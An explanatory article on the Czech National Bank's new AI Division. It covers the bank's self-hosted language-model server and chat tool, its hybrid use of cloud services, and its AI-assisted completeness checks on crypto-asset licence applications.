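# The Czech National Bank's AI Division

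## What is the Czech National Bank, and what did it decide in July 2026?

The Czech National Bank (CNB) is the central bank of the Czech Republic. On 30 July 2026, its governing body, the Bank Board, decided to create the AI Division, which coordinates the bank's use of artificial intelligence (AI). The board placed the division in the Information Systems Department from 1 August. Economists, supervisors and programmers at the CNB had already worked with AI, but in separate units. The board put this work under one head, Janis Aliapulios, without increasing the bank's total number of posts.

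### The bank and its structure

The main task of the Czech National Bank (CNB) under Czech law is to keep prices stable, which it does chiefly by setting interest rates. According to the disclosure it publishes under the Czech freedom-of-information act, the CNB also issues banknotes and coins and manages their circulation, administers payments and clearing between banks, monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, and supervises financial firms, including banks, credit unions, insurers, investment firms and pension funds. In some countries a separate authority supervises these firms. Because the CNB both sets interest rates and supervises firms, a single AI team has to serve economists, who work largely with statistics, and supervisors, who read confidential documents from private firms.

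The bank's assets are large relative to the Czech economy. In *Governor's Talk at UChicago* (2026), Governor Aleš Michl put its reserve portfolio at 176 billion US dollars, about 45% of the country's annual output. The Czech National Bank's *Financial Statements and Independent Auditor's Report as at 31 December 2025* show CZK 3.34 trillion in claims on foreign institutions, most of it in securities, and CZK 209 billion in gold. Fixed assets, such as buildings, equipment and software, came to CZK 3.4 billion, less than a thousandth of the foreign claims and gold combined. A few AI servers are a small purchase for an institution of this kind. The bank has its headquarters in Prague and regional offices in six other cities.

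The Bank Board has seven members, including the governor and two deputy governors. The Czech president appoints them for six-year terms, and nobody may serve more than two. The board sets monetary policy and collectively manages the bank's organisation. The bank is divided into departments (*sekce* in Czech), each led by an executive director who reports to the board. Departments contain smaller units called divisions (*odbor* in the singular), each with its own head.

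According to the Czech National Bank's *Division of responsibilities of the CNB Bank Board* (2024), the board reduced the number of units directly beneath it from 17 to 14 in 2023, and each of its seven members began overseeing two. From December 2024, Karina Kubelková oversaw the Information Systems Department and the department for cash and payments. The governor, Michl, oversaw the General Secretariat and the Administration Department, so he did not oversee the bank's IT under that arrangement.

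The Czech National Bank's Information Systems Department runs the bank's computers and software, sets its IT security policy, manages IT projects and staffs the help desk. Before the AI Division existed, *Information Systems Department*, the bank's list of the department's units and duties, showed three divisions: information systems, infrastructure and IT operation, and architecture and IT security.

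The board creates and closes divisions as part of its ordinary business. In December 2025 it abolished the External Economic Relations Division and split that division's work between two others, according to the Czech National Bank's *Organisational changes in the Monetary Department*.

### Aleš Michl's advocacy of AI

Michl has been governor since July 2022. He holds a doctorate in finance, and before joining the CNB he worked as an investment strategist at a commercial bank and co-founded a fund that managed assets by algorithm, according to his Singapore FinTech Festival speaker biography, *Aleš Michl*.

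Michl has argued publicly for AI since at least early 2025, when he co-wrote the bank's first article on using it to forecast inflation. In a speech to students in Plzeň that April, *Imagine a world where algorithms and technology assist us* (Michl, 2025), he traced the bank's pilot projects to an idea that came up at one of his breakfast meetings with staff. He named several products under test and said programming with AI was the key. He also predicted that the CNB would use AI in financial supervision for analysis and, in selected areas, for "automated decision-making".

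In February 2026, an interviewer in Chicago asked Michl whether the bank planned to use AI more. He answered "Yes, significantly," but also said that central bankers like himself "are not the biggest innovators". The Czech National Bank's *Governor's speeches and interviews* includes two later lectures on AI forecasting, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April and at Kyoto University in November.

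Shortly before the board created the division, the bank posted an interview with its governor, Michl, on its website, titled *Stavíme ČNB s AI v základech a digitální korunou* (roughly, "We are building the CNB with AI in its foundations and with a digital koruna"). Jan Sedlák quoted from it in *ČNB založila sekci pro AI*, an article for the Czech technology news site Lupa.cz. Asked how the bank uses or will use AI, Michl spoke of cleaning up the house and its internal processes. He linked this to staff cuts, and the layoffs in Sedlák's headline come from that remark.

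Michl's statements are good evidence of what the bank's leadership wants, but weaker evidence of what the tools achieve, because he co-authored some of the bank's studies of AI forecasting.

### Machine learning, language models and open weights

The CNB's announcements use "AI" for two rather different kinds of software, and the difference matters for judging what the bank does with each.

Machine learning, the broader term, covers methods that fit a model's behaviour to data, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the behaviour down as rules. To estimate next quarter's inflation, for example, a programmer could write a rule that adds a set amount to the estimate if energy prices rise by a tenth. With machine learning, the programmer instead supplies years of past figures for energy prices, wages and the exchange rate, along with the inflation that followed. A training procedure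 compares the model's estimates with actual inflation, slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes the final rule, and if the model has many parameters, nobody may be able to put it into words. A close fit to past data proves little by itself, because a flexible enough model can reproduce old figures without capturing anything that will hold next year. Researchers therefore test such models on data that they kept out of the training.

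A large language model (LLM) is a machine-learning model with billions of parameters, trained on very large amounts of text. Its basic training task is to predict the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. When a user types a request, or prompt, the software computes a likely next fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, the chat service of the American company OpenAI, runs on LLMs. The same procedure can produce a summary, a translation or computer code, so one tool can serve both a lawyer and a statistician, but it can also produce fluent sentences that are false.

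One common way to reduce such errors is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which the CNB was testing in 2025. The system searches a set of documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Michl said in his Plzeň speech that RAG gives accurate answers. It ties the answer to a source that a person can check, but the search may miss the right passage, or the model may misstate it.

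The bank's economists have forecast inflation with both language models and smaller statistical models. Their first article on the subject, *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, described AI models as independent of any economic theory and as the distilled experience of millions of people. The second description fits only language models, and it is hard to reconcile with the first, since a model trained on people's writing has presumably absorbed a good deal of economic theory.

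An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run on their own computers, though the developer may keep the training data private. A closed model runs on the provider's machines, so users have to send their prompts there. The difference matters to a bank supervisor because it handles confidential documents. If the model runs on the supervisor's own server, the documents can stay in the building, but the institution has to buy and maintain the hardware. The CNB's internal chat tool works this way, although the bank also pays for outside services such as ChatGPT.

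### The decision

The board met on Thursday 30 July 2026. The CNB announced the outcome the next day, and the division started on Saturday 1 August. By comparison, the closure of the External Economic Relations Division took effect seven weeks after the board decided on it. The new division's quick start suggests that its people and tasks were largely in place already, which agrees with the bank's own account of the change.

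The Czech National Bank announced the division in a three-paragraph press release, *New AI Division to be established in the Information Systems Department* (2026). The bank said the division's objective would be to accelerate the deployment of AI and machine learning and to support the bank's development in innovative technologies more generally. It would create the division by reorganising existing resources, without increasing the total number of positions.

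This commitment covers only the bank's total number of posts, not how many of them the division has, which units gave them up, or how much the bank spends on equipment. In the interview that Sedlák quoted, Michl said that the board had given cybersecurity and technology an "unlimited budget", and the bank then enlarged its AI server in October.

### What the division has to do

The division's most general task is to coordinate the introduction of AI in all the bank's units. According to the Czech National Bank's web page *AI & Data Science*, which the bank has updated since the summer, this means removing duplicate initiatives, spreading good practice among departments, and connecting departments with the IT teams that provide technical support and security. For example, if the supervisors and the statisticians each want a program that extracts figures from scanned reports, the division should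 notice, and the bank should end up with one program.

The board also asked the division to set priorities and direction for the bank's use of AI. This is potentially its most powerful task, because a team that ranks projects can also delay some of them. But the division is one level below the departments whose work it coordinates, and their executive directors report directly to the board. The CNB has not explained who decides when a department wants a tool that the division ranks low. In such cases the division will probably depend on the board's support, and it can expect some under the current governor.

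The division also designs what the CNB calls its AI architecture and adapts it as the bank's needs change. Architecture here means which models the bank uses, whose machines they run on, which data they can reach and how they connect to the programs staff already have. The biggest choice is between the bank's own servers and outside cloud services. The trade publication Central Banking reported in *CNB to create dedicated department to implement AI* that the bank is building self-hosted capabilities to keep data safe and plans to use a mixture of the two. The Information Systems Department already had a division for architecture and IT security, whose work partly overlaps with the new division's.

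According to the press release, the AI Division must take data protection and security into account when it sets priorities, and is to maintain "the highest standards" of both. This wording gives the division a say in which uses of AI are acceptable, while the department's security specialists remain responsible for the technical protection of the systems. The division is to cooperate with them, which is necessary because a supervisor's files may contain a bank's internal risk reports or an applicant's business plan, and a tool that is harmless for drafting a public notice may be unsuitable for those.

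Finally, the division is to promote broader practical use of AI "with measurable benefits". Together with the IT specialists and representatives of other departments, it is also to "promote and implement specific solutions". The Czech National Bank did not name a measure in the release. Possible measures include the days that staff need to process an application, the average error of a forecast, or the hours that a routine report takes. Each would have to be compared with a figure from before the tool was introduced. For work that had already changed by August 2026, the bank can make that comparison only if somebody recorded the earlier figure at the time.

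### What came before, and why the bank centralised

Until August 2026, the CNB's work on AI developed in several parts of the bank. The bank bought its first few dozen ChatGPT licences in 2024, and in December of that year it opened a shared computing environment, the Data Science Laboratory, to analysts and programmers. Economists tried AI on inflation forecasts, and supervisors used it to help with a wave of applications from crypto-asset firms. The bank presented much of this work publicly under the name of its innovation hub, CNB Lab. The Czech National Bank's *ČNB Lab* describes the hub as a platform that brings the bank's innovation projects together and offers a single point of access to information about them. The hub has three modules, which cover AI and data science, a digital asset pilot, and payments.

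The Coordination Group for AI at first coordinated the units, and the Czech National Bank (CNB) presents the AI Division as its successor. The CNB has not published the group's membership or powers. Usually, members of a coordinating group keep their main jobs elsewhere, and the group can do little more than get them to agree. A division has a head, permanent staff and a place in the chain of command.

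The case for the change is that scattered work causes familiar problems. Two units may pay for the same thing, one team's lessons may never reach the next, and security staff may hear of a tool only after colleagues have begun to use it. The CNB mentions duplication among the problems the division is meant to remove, but it has given no example of overlapping projects, so an outsider cannot tell how much waste there was.

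One drawback of centralising is that a team in the IT department learns about other departments' problems second-hand. The people who know what a licence application should contain, for example, work in supervision. The CNB therefore has representatives of the other departments help develop each solution. Whether this works will depend on how much time those departments give their representatives to do this.

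### The head of the division

Janis Aliapulios has a degree in international business from the Prague University of Economics and Business. He started as a journalist at the radio station Rádio Zet and then worked at the business daily Hospodářské noviny. He later became spokesperson and analyst at the Office of the Czech Fiscal Council, which supports the country's independent monitor of public finances. From 2021 to 2024 he was a consultant on communications, press relations and investor relations, mainly in economic and business matters. In February 2024 he became an adviser to the Bank Board, where, according to the Czech National Bank, he was responsible for coordinating CNB Lab's activities.

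### Division or department?

The board created an AI division (*odbor*) within the Czech National Bank's IT department (*sekce*), to use the bank's own English terms. The bank's announcement is titled *V sekci informatiky vznikne nový odbor AI* ("A new AI division will be created in the IT department"). Some press reports describe the unit differently. The headline of the Lupa.cz article calls it a *sekce*, although Sedlák's text correctly describes a new *odbor* within the IT *sekce*. Central Banking reversed the bank's English terms and wrote of an AI "department" inside a "computer science division".

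Calling the unit a division rather than a department makes the change appear smaller. A new department would have been the fifteenth unit directly under the board, which had cut the number to 14 three years earlier. Its executive director would have reported to the board, whereas the head of a division reports to the executive director of the department that contains it.

### What the bank has not published

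By 5 December 2026, four months after the AI division began work, the CNB had not published the division's headcount, budget, targets or deadlines, or said which units its staff came from. The bank had other AI news that autumn. In September, employees gained access to a chatbot that answers human resources questions. In November, Michl gave his lecture in Kyoto, and he and his co-authors updated their study of how accurately AI models estimate economic growth. The bank also plans to buy more AI hardware in 2027.

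## Which AI systems does the bank run, and where does its data go?

The Czech National Bank runs some AI tools on its own server and uses others that American technology companies run in their data centres. It started with outside services in 2024 and put its current AI server into operation in February 2026. Every employee now has a chat tool of each type, so where a document goes depends on which one the employee uses.

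### How the bank acquired its tools

In 2024, the bank bought licences for ChatGPT Team, the version for small groups. The Data Science Laboratory followed that December. Staff there use languages such as Python and R for statistics, economic research and machine learning. Each user works in a container, an isolated share of the laboratory's computing capacity. People on the same task share data through group drives and code through GitLab, a system that records every change to a program. IT staff administer the environment and regularly scan its software for security flaws, which would be harder if each analyst installed the software on a separate computer.

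In mid-2025 the bank gave all employees Microsoft's Copilot Chat. It also bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organisations, for selected experts to test in different parts of the bank. An OpenAI order form (2025) lists the CNB's "ChatGPT services" at $68,400 for the year from September 2025. The published copy leaves out the type and number of licences. With 100 users, that would be $57 per person a month, and with 200 users, $28.50. The bank is also testing Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and Google's Gemini.

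By then the bank was already running some language models on its own machines, but slowly. In autumn 2025 it borrowed a server with an H100, a GPU from the American chip designer NVIDIA, to find out how much an upgrade would help. It reported significant increases in speed and output quality but gave no figures. A faster chip should increase speed, but it does not improve the same model's answers, so the gain in quality presumably came from larger or less compressed models that the older machines could not run well.

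The bank then bought a Dell PowerEdge XE7740 server with four H200s, which went into operation in February 2026. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but belongs to the same generation of NVIDIA chips, Hopper, which NVIDIA has since followed with Blackwell. According to Sedlák's *Guvernér Michl osobně namontoval grafické karty Nvidia*, each H200 has 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory, and the server also has two 48-core Intel processors and 1,024 GB of ordinary memory.

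The server made it practical to offer all employees a local chat tool, CNB AI Chat, which opened in spring 2026. The HR Bot followed in September. In October the bank doubled the number of H200s to eight.

The tender for the four extra cards, CNB's *Rozšíření serveru o grafické karty* (2026), is dated 23 July, a week before the board decided to create the AI Division. Milan Zirnsák, executive director of the Information Systems Department, was one of its two signatories. The lowest bid would win, and the bank could cancel the tender if every bid exceeded CZK 4.9 million before VAT, although Michl has spoken of an unlimited budget for technology. That sum covered the cards, additional ordinary memory, installation and testing, and the bank may have paid less.

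The table shows where each of the main tools processes what employees type into it.

| Tool | Introduced | Users | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Team | 2024 | Several dozen licence holders | OpenAI's cloud |
| Copilot Chat | Mid-2025 | All employees | Microsoft's cloud |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 2025 | Selected experts | OpenAI's cloud |
| CNB AI Chat | Spring 2026 | All employees | The bank's server |
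| HR Bot | September 2026 | All employees | The bank's server |

### What happens to a question

Suppose an employee opens CNB AI Chat in a browser to summarize a confidential ten-page memo. The chat window comes from OpenWebUI, a freely available program that the bank runs itself and that contains no language model of its own. When the employee uploads the memo and types a request, OpenWebUI extracts the memo's text, combines it with the request and any earlier messages, and sends everything over the bank's network to the AI server. Software on the server splits the text into fragments called tokens, the GPUs compute the answer token by token, and OpenWebUI displays the words as they arrive. According to the Czech National Bank, conversations and documents stay inside its secure internal environment.

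If the employee pastes the same memo into ChatGPT, the text goes over the internet to OpenAI's servers. Encryption protects it on the way, but OpenAI has to decrypt it because the model can only work with readable text. How long OpenAI keeps a copy depends on the contract and the settings. Business contracts usually bar the provider from training models on a customer's text. This protection is useful, but it depends on the provider keeping its promise and securing its systems, whereas the bank can inspect and control its own server.

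Even a chat tool that keeps its text inside the bank needs limits on who can open which conversations and documents. A central bank has many secrets that some of its employees should not see, such as a draft decision on interest rates or a supervisor's file on a troubled lender.

Programmers can also use the local models without the chat window. The Data Science Laboratory provides an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the models. An economist could use it, for instance, to have a model sort thousands of company reports by topic without pasting in each one by hand. The API accepts requests in the format that OpenAI uses for its own service, so a programmer can switch a program between OpenAI's cloud and the bank's server with few changes.

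### Assistants with their own documents

CNB AI Chat lets selected advanced users build assistants that answer from a particular set of documents, which the bank calls a knowledge base. Such assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation, a combination of search and a language model that the bank was testing in 2025. The bank has not described how the HR Bot works, but answering questions about staff rules is a typical use of retrieval-augmented generation.

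The builder of such an assistant first uploads the documents, and the software cuts them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A small model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, or vector. It is trained to give similar vectors to passages with similar meanings, even if they share few words. The software stores the vectors along with the text.

When an employee asks how much unused holiday carries over to next year, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector *q*. The software compares it with the vector *p* of each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

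similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question has the vector (0.9, 0.1) and a passage on annual leave has (0.8, 0.2), their similarity is 0.99. A passage on parking permits with the vector (0.1, 0.9) has a similarity of only 0.22. The software puts the few most similar passages into the prompt, together with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. The language model then writes the answer.

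The model's parameters stay the same throughout. To update the assistant after a rule changes, staff only have to replace the document, which is much easier than retraining the model. But if nobody removes last year's leave policy when the new one is added, the search may well return the old passage, and the assistant will give a wrong answer that cites a real source. Splitting documents into passages also causes errors, for example when a rule falls into one passage and its exception into the next.

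For a single document, an employee can skip the search and upload the whole text into the chat. The model can then use all of it at once, as long as it fits into the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take into account. Longer windows need more GPU memory, which was one reason Michl gave for buying the additional cards.

### The two models in CNB AI Chat

CNB AI Chat offers two open-weight models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GPT-OSS 120B comes from OpenAI, which released it in August 2025. Running Qwen on the bank's server sends no data to Alibaba, which matters because Czech authorities have warned about Chinese AI products.

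In the Qwen model's name, "122B" means that it has 122 billion parameters, and "A10B" means that about 10 billion of them are active at any one time. An ordinary model uses every parameter to compute every token, but Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The division of labour among the experts emerges in training and often makes little sense to a human reader; nobody assigns them subjects such as law or economics. GPT-OSS 120B has the same kind of design, with about 5 billion active parameters.

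The design saves time because the GPUs only have to read the active parameters from memory to produce each token, and this reading often limits the speed of an answer. The specifications in Alza's *NVIDIA H200 NVL Passive PCIe 141GB with NVIDIA AI Enterprise*, a listing from a Czech electronics retailer, imply that one card can read about 4,900 GB a second. If each parameter takes two bytes, Qwen's active parameters come to 20 GB, which a card could read in about 4 thousandths of a second. Reading all 122 billion parameters, or 244 GB, would take about 50 thousandths of a second. In practice other work slows both down, but the ratio explains why a model of this size can answer at a comfortable pace.

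The design does not save memory. The router may choose different experts for the next token, so all the parameters have to be loaded on the GPUs.

Employees can use Qwen in an "instant" or a "thinking" mode, both of which use the same parameters. In instant mode, the model starts its answer immediately. In thinking mode, it first writes out intermediate steps, which may include a plan, a calculation or a check of an earlier step, and then uses them to write the answer. At 50 tokens a second, for example, a 200-token answer takes 4 seconds, or 64 seconds if the model first writes 3,000 tokens of intermediate steps. The extra wait is pointless for translating a short email, but it may be worthwhile for checking whether the figures in two tables agree.

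The Czech National Bank says the models also differ in speed, analytical ability, how up to date they are, and whether they can handle more than text. GPT-OSS 120B works only with text, while Qwen can also take in images, which makes it the natural choice for a photograph of a chart or a scanned page.

### How much memory the models need

The memory needed to store a model's parameters is the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. That size depends on the precision, which is the number of bits used to store each parameter. A parameter takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. Lower precision rounds the parameters more coarsely. This often reduces quality only slightly, but the loss tends to grow as the precision falls.

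With the round figures in the models' names, the parameters need the following amounts of memory.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| Both together | 484 GB | 242 GB | 121 GB |

Four H200s have 564 GB of memory in total, and eight have 1,128 GB. Both models would have fitted on the original four cards even at 16-bit precision, with 80 GB left over. There was probably more room than that, because OpenAI released GPT-OSS 120B with most of its parameters already at about 4 bits. With Qwen at 16 bits and GPT-OSS at 4, the two would take up 304 GB, leaving 260 GB free on four cards or 824 GB on eight. The bank has not said which precision it uses.

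The server uses the free GPU memory to store intermediate results for every token of a conversation while a model answers, so that it does not have to recompute them for each new token. A short question from one employee needs little memory, but if fifty employees each upload a long report, the memory can run out, and some of them then have to wait.

The bank could thus load the two models without the second set of cards. This is consistent with Michl's explanation, quoted by Sedlák, that more memory would allow models with longer context windows, for longer documents and harder tasks, and would let the bank run several models at once, each for a different purpose. The new cards also make room for larger models. A model with 400 billion parameters needs 800 GB at 16-bit precision, which is too much for four cards but not for eight.

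The CNB asked in its tender for four cards "in bridge mode", which means that a connector joins the cards so they can exchange data directly. The server probably has two such groups of four, and data would move more slowly between the groups than within them. If so, the machine is better suited to running different models side by side than to spreading one very large model over all eight cards.

### Own server or cloud?

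Confidentiality is the best argument for the bank's own server. Michl told Lupa.cz that running models locally is ideal for confidential data, because the data do not leave the bank's infrastructure. If a supervised firm's document leaked from a cloud provider, the bank would have to answer for it, even if the provider was at fault.

Running models on its own server also lets the bank control which versions it uses. Cloud providers regularly update and withdraw models, so an economist who wants to repeat last year's experiment may find that the model is gone. The bank can keep a downloaded model for as long as it likes, and a foreign company cannot cut off access to it, although the bank still depends on foreign companies for chips and new models.

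The cost is harder to judge. Alza lists a single H200 at CZK 789,999, so eight would cost about CZK 6.3 million, or CZK 2.1 million a year if they last three years. The year's order from OpenAI comes to about CZK 1.4 million at 21 koruna to the dollar. On these figures the cards cost more, but they serve every employee, while the ChatGPT licences went to a limited group. The price of the cards also excludes the rest of the server, the electricity and the salaries of the staff who maintain it.

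A server costs nearly the same whether ten people use it or a thousand, until it reaches capacity, while cloud providers usually charge by the user or by the amount of text. The server therefore tends to be cheaper when use is heavy, but the bank's web page on its AI tools gives no figures for how much employees use CNB AI Chat.

The cloud models are more capable than the ones the bank runs itself. In late 2026 the strongest models were closed, and the best open-weight models trailed them by some months. The bank's own models are even further behind. By December 2026 GPT-OSS 120B was 16 months old, and both it and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B are small enough to leave more than half of the enlarged server's memory free. Employees may hardly notice the difference in summaries, translations and simple questions about a document. It is likely to be more noticeable in long programming tasks or in analysis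 with many steps. The bank evidently sees some value in the closed models, since it pays for ChatGPT Enterprise and is testing Claude and Gemini.

As a supervisor, the bank does some of its hardest analysis on its most confidential documents, which it has the most reason to keep away from the strongest models. It can narrow the gap in capability by moving to better open-weight models as they appear, and the October expansion gives it room to do so. Hardware alone cannot close the gap, because the bank cannot download the closed models.

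Upkeep is another disadvantage of self-hosting. Somebody at the bank has to install security updates, replace failed parts, test new models and help users when an answer takes too long. The Czech National Bank describes a single AI server, so a serious fault could stop CNB AI Chat and the HR Bot for everyone, unless the bank has a backup it has not mentioned. The manufacturer's warranty on the server runs until January 2029. The hardware will keep working after that, but chips improve so quickly that the bank will probably want to replace it within a few years. A cloud provider handles upkeep and replacement for all its customers at once and includes the cost in its price.

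### The hybrid approach

"So far we are taking a hybrid path," Michl said in the comments that Sedlák quotes, with part of the bank's AI running on its own infrastructure and part in the cloud. He added that time would tell whether the future belonged to a hybrid arrangement or to the cloud alone. He did not mention running everything locally, although he had just enlarged the bank's server. This suggests that he sees the server as a complement to the cloud, possibly a temporary one.

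The bank's tenders also point to a growing role for the cloud. In May 2026 it sought outside specialists to support and develop its AI systems in Microsoft Azure, which rents out computing power and software in Microsoft's data centres, according to TED's *Rámcová dohoda na zajištění externích kapacit* (2026), a notice on the European Union's procurement website. The agreement would last four years, involve up to three suppliers and cost at most CZK 20 million, according to Patterno's *AI Cloud Solutions on Microsoft Azure* (2026), a summary on a site that collects tenders. That is about four times the limit for the October expansion of the server. The agreement pays for four years of specialists' work and the expansion mainly for equipment, but the two sums show that the cloud is more than a minor part of the bank's AI work.

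Unlike an ordinary chat subscription, Azure lets the bank build its own applications, connect them to its own data and decide who has access. But the machines belong to Microsoft, so the bank has to trust Microsoft with whatever it sends.

A hybrid system works only if each document goes to the right place. When the bank builds its own application, the designers can ensure this in advance, for example by allowing a program that reads supervisory files to connect only to the local models. Chat is harder to control because every employee has both Copilot Chat and CNB AI Chat, and someone in a hurry may paste a confidential paragraph into whichever one is open. CNB AI Chat, the local tool, reduces this risk by giving employees a safe alternative, but only if it is good enough that they want to use it. Better local models and shorter waiting times can therefore improve security as well as convenience.

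### The governor and the graphics cards

In October 2026 Michl fitted new cards into the server himself and posted photographs on X. Sedlák wrote that he installed all four, but a commentary in the business daily Hospodářské noviny mentioned only the eighth card. The tender had made installation the supplier's job and required a declaration that the work would not affect the warranty, so the supplier's technicians were presumably with him.

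Rostislav Kocman (2026), who chairs the Czech Association of Electronic Communications, wrote the commentary, *Umělá inteligence v Česku po habsbursku. Nejdřív razítko, pak možná server* (roughly, "Artificial intelligence in Czechia, Habsburg style. First the rubber stamp, then maybe a server"). He said the photographs had drawn both admiration and mockery, and he linked to another article in the paper. That article's web address contains the question of what office Michl wants to run for and the claim that he has already overtaken politicians at self-promotion.

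Kocman mainly criticized the rest of the Czech state, where he said officials hold a conference on AI in public administration, evaluate it, and then set up a working group to prepare material for the next one. He felt that there had been more AI conferences than pilot projects in the country in recent years. The central bank, by contrast, tries things out. He compared the server to the bank's million-dollar test portfolio of bitcoin and other digital assets, which he described as another case where the bank chose an experiment over a study.

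Kocman's comparison is an impression, made without counting the conferences or the pilots. It is also a little unfair to other offices, since few have a central bank's money or its freedom in spending it. But the CNB was unusual in having an eight-card server and a local chat tool for all its employees within about a year of borrowing its first H100.

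## How did AI help the bank handle crypto licence applications?

In 2025 the CNB received 258 applications from firms that wanted to provide crypto-asset services, most of them at the end of July. Its staff used AI to check the documents for gaps and contradictions, but decided on each application themselves. The bank says AI sped up the work, but it has not published figures on the time saved or the errors made.

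### What a crypto firm has to prove

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, requires firms to be authorised before they hold crypto-assets such as bitcoin for clients, exchange them, run a trading platform or give investment advice about them. Until 2025, a Czech firm needed only an ordinary trade licence, which required no proof of professional qualifications. The CNB became responsible for authorisation on 15 February 2025.

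Bank Board member Jan Procházka explained in the Czech National Bank's *CNB issues the first six authorisations under the MiCA Regulation* (2026) that the bank examines a provider's risk management, internal controls, organisation and capital. An authorisation does not mean that the bank considers an investment safe.

An application is a long file about the firm. *Article 62 Application for authorisation as a crypto-asset service provider*, a page from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, lists what the law requires it to contain. The firm has to submit a programme of operations, proof of capital, evidence that its managers are competent and of good repute, and the identity of its main owners. It must also describe its defences against money laundering, its IT systems, its plan for continuing business after a disruption, and how it keeps clients' assets apart from its own. The European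 Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/305* (2025) specifies the details, and a companion regulation prescribes standard forms.

A law firm that worked on one of the first Czech licences wrote on the legal website epravo.cz that the licensing process puts the most emphasis on management and on risk control by a specialist risk manager. The risk manager may appear in the organisation chart, the CV, the risk policy and the budget, so a reviewer has to check that all four agree.

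### The deadlines and the July rush

Under ESMA's *Article 63 Assessment of the application for authorisation and grant or refusal*, the supervisor must acknowledge an application within five working days and check within 25 whether it is complete. If something is missing, the supervisor sets a deadline for the applicant to supply it. Once the application is complete, the supervisor has 40 working days to decide. It can pause this 40-day period for up to 20 working days by asking for further information.

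MiCA let existing firms continue under national rules for up to 18 months, until 1 July 2026, but member states could shorten this period. Germany, Ireland and Spain chose 12 months and Finland chose six, according to the law firm Skadden's *MiCA Update* (2025). Czechia allowed the full period, but only for firms that were in business under a trade licence before 30 December 2024 and applied by 31 July 2025, as the Czech National Bank's *The CNB’s area of competence under the regulation on markets in crypto-assets* explains.

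This condition probably increased the number of weak applications. A firm that applied on time could keep trading for up to 11 more months, even if it had little chance of a licence, and the application fee was only CZK 20,000, according to the legal publication CEE Legal Matters. A firm that merely wanted to keep trading also had no reason to apply before the last week. Experts interviewed for *Česko jako evropské centrum krypta?*, an article in the Czech business daily e15, pointed to another reason for the record number, the signals Czechia had been sending about cryptocurrencies.

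The rush left little time for the first check, which was whether each application was complete. If 200 applications arrived in the last days of July, for example, staff had to check eight every working day until early September. The bank temporarily moved people from other parts of supervision to help.

### What the AI tools did

The Czech National Bank says the AI tools review the content of documents, identify inconsistencies between them, and detect missing information. It has not described the procedure in detail, but a language model can do this kind of work roughly as follows.

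Before the review starts, software extracts the text from each file, including scanned pages. The system then goes through a checklist based on the EU rules to find missing information. For each item, a language model either quotes a passage that meets the requirement or reports that it found none. An ordinary program can check whether the applicant attached a file called "business continuity plan", but the model can also detect that the file contains only a promise to write such a plan later.

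Finding inconsistencies is harder because the number of document pairs to compare grows quickly. A file with *n* documents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 30 documents make 435. The practical solution is to have the model extract names, dates, amounts and job titles from every document into one table, with page numbers. The system can then compare all the entries for the same fact.

Content review requires the most judgement. The model assesses whether a document covers what the rule requires, for example whether a policy on client assets explains who can move them and who checks the transfers. It can summarize the policy and point out vague passages, but an official has to decide whether the arrangement would work at that firm.

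The bank ran the tools on its own servers but has not named the models or programs. CNB AI Chat and the current AI server date from 2026, so staff must have used older machines or worked without AI for the first checks after the July rush.

"Artificial intelligence serves exclusively as a supporting tool," Procházka said, adding that CNB experts always decide whether to grant a licence. For crypto licences, the bank therefore did not adopt the automated decision-making that Michl had predicted in Plzeň.

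### An invented example

MiCA requires a provider to hold a minimum amount of capital, which depends on its services and its costs. For a firm that exchanges crypto-assets and holds them for clients, the rule is:

required capital = the larger of €125,000 and one quarter of the previous year's fixed overheads

Suppose a firm has €140,000 in capital. Its financial statements list fixed overheads of €480,000 for last year. A quarter of that is €120,000, which is below the €125,000 minimum, so the minimum applies and the firm has enough capital. But its programme of operations, in a passage about staffing and offices, gives fixed costs of €800,000 for the same year. A quarter of that is €200,000, which would leave the firm €60,000 short.

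Each document looks fine by itself, and different officials may be reading them. An AI tool that puts the two figures side by side is therefore useful, although it cannot determine which is right. The larger figure may include a sister company's costs, or bonuses that the rule allows the firm to deduct. An official has to read both passages and, if they do not explain the difference, ask the applicant.

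Some defects appear in a single document. The National Bank of Slovakia gives a typical example from its own licensing work: a firm managed entirely by one person, who could hardly have the time and range of skills required. A model can extract the number of managers, but the licensing staff have to judge whether one is enough for the firm.

### False alarms and missed defects

If the difference between the two cost figures has an innocent explanation, the tool has raised a false alarm, which takes an official perhaps half an hour to check. If the official passes the question on without checking, the applicant loses days preparing an answer. With 250 applications, even a few false alarms in each would use up much of the time the tool is supposed to save.

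Missing a defect can do far more harm, because the bank might license a firm that lacks the capital to survive a bad year or that mixes its clients' money with its own. No guarantee fund compensates clients who lose money this way, according to Dalibor Chvátal's article *ČNB zakročila proti kryptofirmám bez licence. Některým nařídila okamžitě skončit* on the personal finance site Měšec.cz. A licensed firm can also serve the whole EU after a simple notification, so the bank's mistake may hurt clients in other member states.

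Given these costs, the tool should probably flag doubtful points generously, but the bank still has to decide how much staff should read themselves. In another invented example, an application has to meet 100 requirements and fails 10. The tool flags 9 of the 10 defects, plus 6 points that are in order, so it finds 90% of the defects and 60% of its flags are correct. Staff who check only the 15 flags save most of their time but miss the tenth defect, which is among the other 85 points. Staff who read everything will probably find it, but they save much less time.

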